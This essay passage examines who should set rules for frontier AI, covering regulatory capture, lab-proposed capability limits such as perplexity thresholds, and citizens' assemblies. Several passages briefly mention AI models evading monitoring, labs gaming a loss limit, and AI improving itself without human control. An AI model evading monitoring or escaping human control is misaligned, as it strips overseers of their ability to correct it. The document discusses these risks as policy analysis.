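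Schmidt argued that good results can make up for the public having little say in a policy. For example, people don't vote on interest rates, but most accept this while prices are stable. Schmidt also argued that a good process can't make up for bad results or for the public having no say, though a corrupt or secretive process can discredit a rule that works and that people voted for. If Schmidt is right, letting independent evaluators into the labs will improve the process but won't make up for the public having no say.

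The concentration of AI expertise limits the public's say over policy, because many of the people able to write rules for frontier models have worked at the labs. When the US government set up an AI Safety Institute, it appointed Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, as head of AI safety. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the British institute, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Both had left those companies, and governments would understand the models far less well without such people. Voters can remove the government that appoints them, but the next one would have to recruit from the same small group.

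Companies also help to write the technical standards that supply much of the detail of the EU's AI Act. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that 55 percent of the 143 members of the committee drafting the standards came from companies or consultancies.

An open policy process is difficult when the evidence is secret. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the public needs more information and offers three measurements: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. This is an improvement, but Anthropic itself chose what to measure.

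People can judge the results of a rule more easily when it deals with harms that have already happened than when it guards against a future catastrophe. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, describes software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect ethnic minorities, and software that flags workers for discipline without good cause. A worker flagged this way can tell whether a new law helped without asking anyone at an AI lab. The committee also objected that AI developers can pass legal liability on to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations often have less power to prevent harm.

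### What the public wants from regulation

In April 2025 the Quinnipiac University Poll asked 1,562 American adults whether the people and organisations leading AI development represented their interests. Five percent said yes, 37 percent said no, and 54 percent didn't know enough to say. About one in eight of those with an opinion felt represented. The large undecided group would fit the idea that social distance mostly leaves people without a view of insiders. But the poll came more than a year before the warnings of September 2026, and some of the undecided have probably made up their minds since.

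In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 86 percent of respondents backed independent safety standards for AI even if the standards slowed development, and 9 percent opposed them. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47 percent wanted companies to slow down.

Americans also want the government to control AI, but many distrust the politicians who would do it. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), on the October release of the AP-NORC poll, reports that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. Yet 67 percent disapproved of how President Trump was handling AI, and many trusted neither party with it. One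 respondent, a truck driver in rural Minnesota who expected self-driving trucks to take his job, told the reporters, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

These polls don't show who people think should write the rules. People who take an "independent" standard to mean one written by a university and people who take it to mean one written by a federal agency would both answer yes. Frazier (2026) similarly argues in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls give only broad indications of what kind of regulation people want and from whom.

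### Capture and competence

The usual worry about relying on insiders is capture, in which an industry bends rules to its own benefit. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it can keep out competitors. The legal scholar James Kwak later described a subtler kind of capture. Even without bribes or job offers, regulators may come to think like an industry because they identify with its people, look up to them and meet them socially. If Kwak is right, the public should worry about regulators' social closeness to insiders as well as its own distance from them.

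In June 2023, while Sam Altman was publicly calling for AI regulation, *TIME* revealed that OpenAI had privately lobbied EU officials the year before. The company had argued that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 were not high-risk in themselves. The version of the AI Act that the European Parliament passed that month left out earlier wording that would have treated such systems as high-risk. This doesn't prove that the lobbying caused the change. OpenAI's argument was also reasonable, since the same model can write a poem or screen job applicants. The final act put separate duties on companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models.

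The harm is clearer where company staff apply the rules. The US Federal Aviation Administration had too few specialists to check every part of a new airliner, so it let Boeing employees approve much of the 737 MAX on its behalf. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Congressional investigators reported in 2020 that some of these employees had failed to pass important information to the agency.

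The competence argument for consulting insiders is that rules written without them also fail. In 2013 about 40 countries agreed to control exports of "intrusion software", hoping to keep spyware from repressive governments. They had consulted few of the people who find and fix security flaws. When the US Commerce Department proposed its version in 2015, researchers pointed out that they might need an export licence to tell a foreign company about a security flaw in its software. Hundreds of critical comments followed, and the department backed down. The United States then added security specialists to its negotiating team, and in 2017 the countries exempted the reporting of flaws from the controls.

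Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws in several countries largely assumed that AI improves through ever larger pretraining, just as companies were turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason longer before it answers. The EU, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. A model that gained its abilities another way could fall below that threshold.

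But insiders had helped make the case for such thresholds. Researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind co-wrote a 2023 paper that suggested a threshold of 10^26. The rule became outdated because the technology changed, which shows that regulators need up-to-date advice, not that insiders should decide. The security researchers who corrected the export rule also worked for thousands of companies and universities. If one of them had slanted the advice, others would have had the knowledge and motive to object. Few people could challenge a frontier lab's advice about its own unreleased model in the same way.

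### The labs propose limits on themselves

In late 2026, insiders began to propose limits of their own as well as advising governments. On 23 November, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Jakub Pachocki wanted the labs to share a common measure called perplexity. A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, but a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

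Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose that a model reads a passage word by word, and p is the probability it gave to each word that actually came next. The model's loss, L, is the average of −ln(p), and its perplexity is:

e^L

If the model gave two words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its loss would be 1.39 and its perplexity 4, meaning it was as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely words. Lower scores are better, and Pachocki's idea was that no lab should go below an agreed score until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

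Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but argued that loss alone made a poor limit. Loss measures only pretraining, not reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well.

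In its reply to a proposed AI speed limit, Anthropic compared several OpenAI models, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a composite measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, against 149 for o3. A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

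Kaplan also objected that a lab could easily evade the limit by changing its training so that the loss looked worse without making the model weaker. His other objection was that a limit on pretraining alone would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that behave in ways people didn't intend. He proposed that labs also track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

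This exchange is the best recent case for listening to insiders. Hardly anyone outside the labs had the figures needed to find these flaws, and Anthropic found them within two weeks of the proposal. Pachocki made this possible by publishing OpenAI's scores. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praised the company for disclosing them despite the real harm to itself. Competition also helped, since Anthropic had no reason to spare OpenAI's idea. But rivals will not expose a flaw that suits them both, such as a limit too high for either to reach soon.

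### Who may draw the line

Altman and Brockman wrote that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't.

Deciding where the limit belongs takes more than technical knowledge. Suppose that a new model would bring a person a benefit B if all goes well and a loss L in a catastrophe, and that the chance of catastrophe is p. The person gains on average from going ahead only if:

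p < B / (B + L)

If an ordinary citizen's loss would be 1,000 times the benefit, the highest risk the citizen should accept is about 0.1 percent. An insider with shares in the lab might gain ten times as much and lose the same amount, which raises the insider's limit to about 1 percent. If both agree that the actual risk is 0.5 percent, the insider should want to go ahead and the citizen should want to stop. Neither has made a mistake, and further safety tests would not settle the disagreement. An insider can therefore be honest and right about the danger and still set a limit that most people would reject.

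Governments let experts set acceptable levels of risk. American drug regulators decide which side effects are worth bearing, and few people object that they had no vote. But Congress set the regulators' aim and can change it, companies have to submit their evidence, and the officials who make the decisions are not allowed to own shares in the companies.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord on AI safety. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed it up as an agreement that companies would police themselves. The accord provides for four layers of controls, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", but *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) notes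 that it creates no legal obligations.

Voters elected Trump, so the public arguably had some say in the accord. But nobody in the negotiations represented people whom the technology might harm, and a company that breaks its promise faces only embarrassment. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, presented the accord as companies accepting responsibility, while Dario Amodei called it only "a start".

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law instead. It would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and speed limits to stop AI from improving itself without human control. Amodei wants democratic governments and industry to govern the pace of AI together. A legislature would make the final decision, which answers part of the objection, but the first draft came from the head of a company that the law would regulate. Amodei still rules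 out a halt, the option that 30 percent of Americans prefer.

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) would give the task of setting that pace to a citizens' assembly, in which ordinary people chosen by lottery study a question, hear experts and make recommendations. Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, and her co-author Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, want an assembly that represents the whole of humanity and is independent of both labs and governments.

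They compare the race to a stag hunt, a problem in game theory in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Each is tempted to leave and catch a hare, because a hare is certain and the others might desert. An invented example shows why trust matters. Suppose each lab values a shared slowdown at 4, racing at 3 whatever its rival does, and slowing down alone at 0. If q is the chance that the rival will also slow down, slowing down is worth 4q on average, which is more than 3 only if q is above 75 percent. A lab that is 60 percent sure its rival will slow down will race, even though both would prefer to slow down together.

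A trusted witness could raise that confidence. Landemore and Tang doubt that evaluators can be that witness while labs engage them and define the risk thresholds they apply. An assembly chosen by lottery would have no stake in the race, but it would still depend on the same evaluators to learn what was happening inside the labs. It might make their thresholds more legitimate without making their findings more reliable. A government that distrusts foreign labs may also distrust an assembly chosen by lottery in another country.

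### Asking the public about AI

Governments and companies have tried smaller versions. Some used deliberative polls, a method the political scientist James Fishkin developed. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of people answers a questionnaire, reads balanced briefing papers, discusses them in small groups, questions experts who disagree with one another, and then answers the questionnaire again.

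| Exercise | Who took part | Subject | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans, online | What rules a chatbot should follow | Anthropic trained an experimental model on the rules |
| Meta and Stanford University, 2023 | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | How chatbots should behave | Advice to Meta, which kept the decision |
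| Taiwan's digital ministry, 2024 | 447 people, recruited by text messages to 200,000 random numbers | Online fraud and false information | A law that year made platforms verify advertisers |
| Belgian government, 2024 | 60 people drawn by lot, over three weekends | The future of AI in Europe | Recommendations to European leaders |

Taiwan's exercise had the clearest effect. Scammers had been using fake videos of well-known people in advertisements, and participants broadly supported making platforms responsible for checking who paid for the ads. Within months, parliament passed a law requiring this, though it might have done so anyway, because the scams were notorious and hardly anyone defended them.

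The Belgian panel finished in April 2024, after EU negotiators had settled the AI Act, so it could influence only later decisions.

In Anthropic's exercise, participants proposed rules and voted on one another's suggestions, without briefings or experts. Their rules overlapped by about half with Anthropic's own. A model trained on the participants' rules showed less social bias in tests than one trained on Anthropic's, and was about as capable. In 2024 the company added only one principle from the exercise, on respect for disabled people, to the rules for its commercial models.

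The public's advice was about how chatbots should behave, which a company can change without giving up much. Neither Anthropic nor Meta asked participants whether to build a more powerful model, or how quickly, which is what September's warnings were about. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign supported by groups such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, wants to go further by making community assemblies and global deliberation part of international AI governance.

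The best evidence that citizens can handle a bigger technical decision comes from nuclear power. South Korea's president, Moon Jae-in, had promised to scrap two partly built reactors, but in 2017 his government asked 471 citizens, drawn from a survey of 20,000, to decide whether to finish them. They studied the question for about a month and heard specialists from both sides. At the start 37 percent wanted to finish the reactors and more than a third were undecided. In the final vote 59.5 percent chose to finish them, and the government went ahead. Most participants also wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power in future.

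South Korea could find nuclear engineers for and against the reactors, many of whom didn't work at the plant. A citizens' assembly on an unreleased AI model would have to get most of its facts from the developer's employees, or from evaluators bound by the developer's terms. It could still question them in public and ask former staff to respond, which people answering a poll can't do.

### When participation is a show

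Critics of public consultation suspect that officials and companies use it to win approval for decisions they have already made. In 1969 the American planner Sherry Arnstein described an eight-rung ladder of participation, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. She put consultation in the middle, among the forms of tokenism, because the people in charge can listen and then do as they please. Most of the AI exercises were consultations on that scale. Britain's *GM Nation?* debate drew a similar suspicion and was open to anyone who turned up.

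After France's "yellow vest" protests, President Emmanuel Macron asked 150 randomly chosen citizens to propose climate policies and promised to pass their proposals on "without filter". Despite this promise, the government weakened or dropped many of them. When the citizens met again in 2021, they gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated their work. Ignoring an assembly may damage a policy's legitimacy more than not holding one, since its members can describe in detail how they were ignored.

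The Korean case is the natural reply to this objection. Moon's government had already taken a side on the question, but it promised in advance to respect the verdict and kept its word after losing. Outsiders can therefore judge whether an exercise is serious by whether the sponsor could lose, whereas a lab that asked the public to choose a chatbot's manners would have very little at stake.

Almost nobody would know the members of even a serious assembly. If it had 100 members who each knew 611 people, with no overlap, about one American in 5,600 would know a member, far fewer than know an AI insider. Everyone else would again have to accept the word of strangers, though these strangers would have no shares in the company and would have started out knowing as little as everyone else.

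People may be persuaded by strangers' advice if they know that the strangers are like them and have studied the question. Since 2010, panels of about two dozen randomly chosen voters in Oregon have spent several days examining proposed laws before a referendum, and the state has printed their conclusions in the pamphlet it sends to every voter. The 2010 panel opposed longer compulsory prison sentences by 21 votes to 3. In an experiment during the campaign, people who read the panel's page were much less likely to support the measure than people who didn't. The readers had never met the panel's members, and knew only that the members were voters like themselves who had looked into it. The measure still passed, because many voters never read the page.
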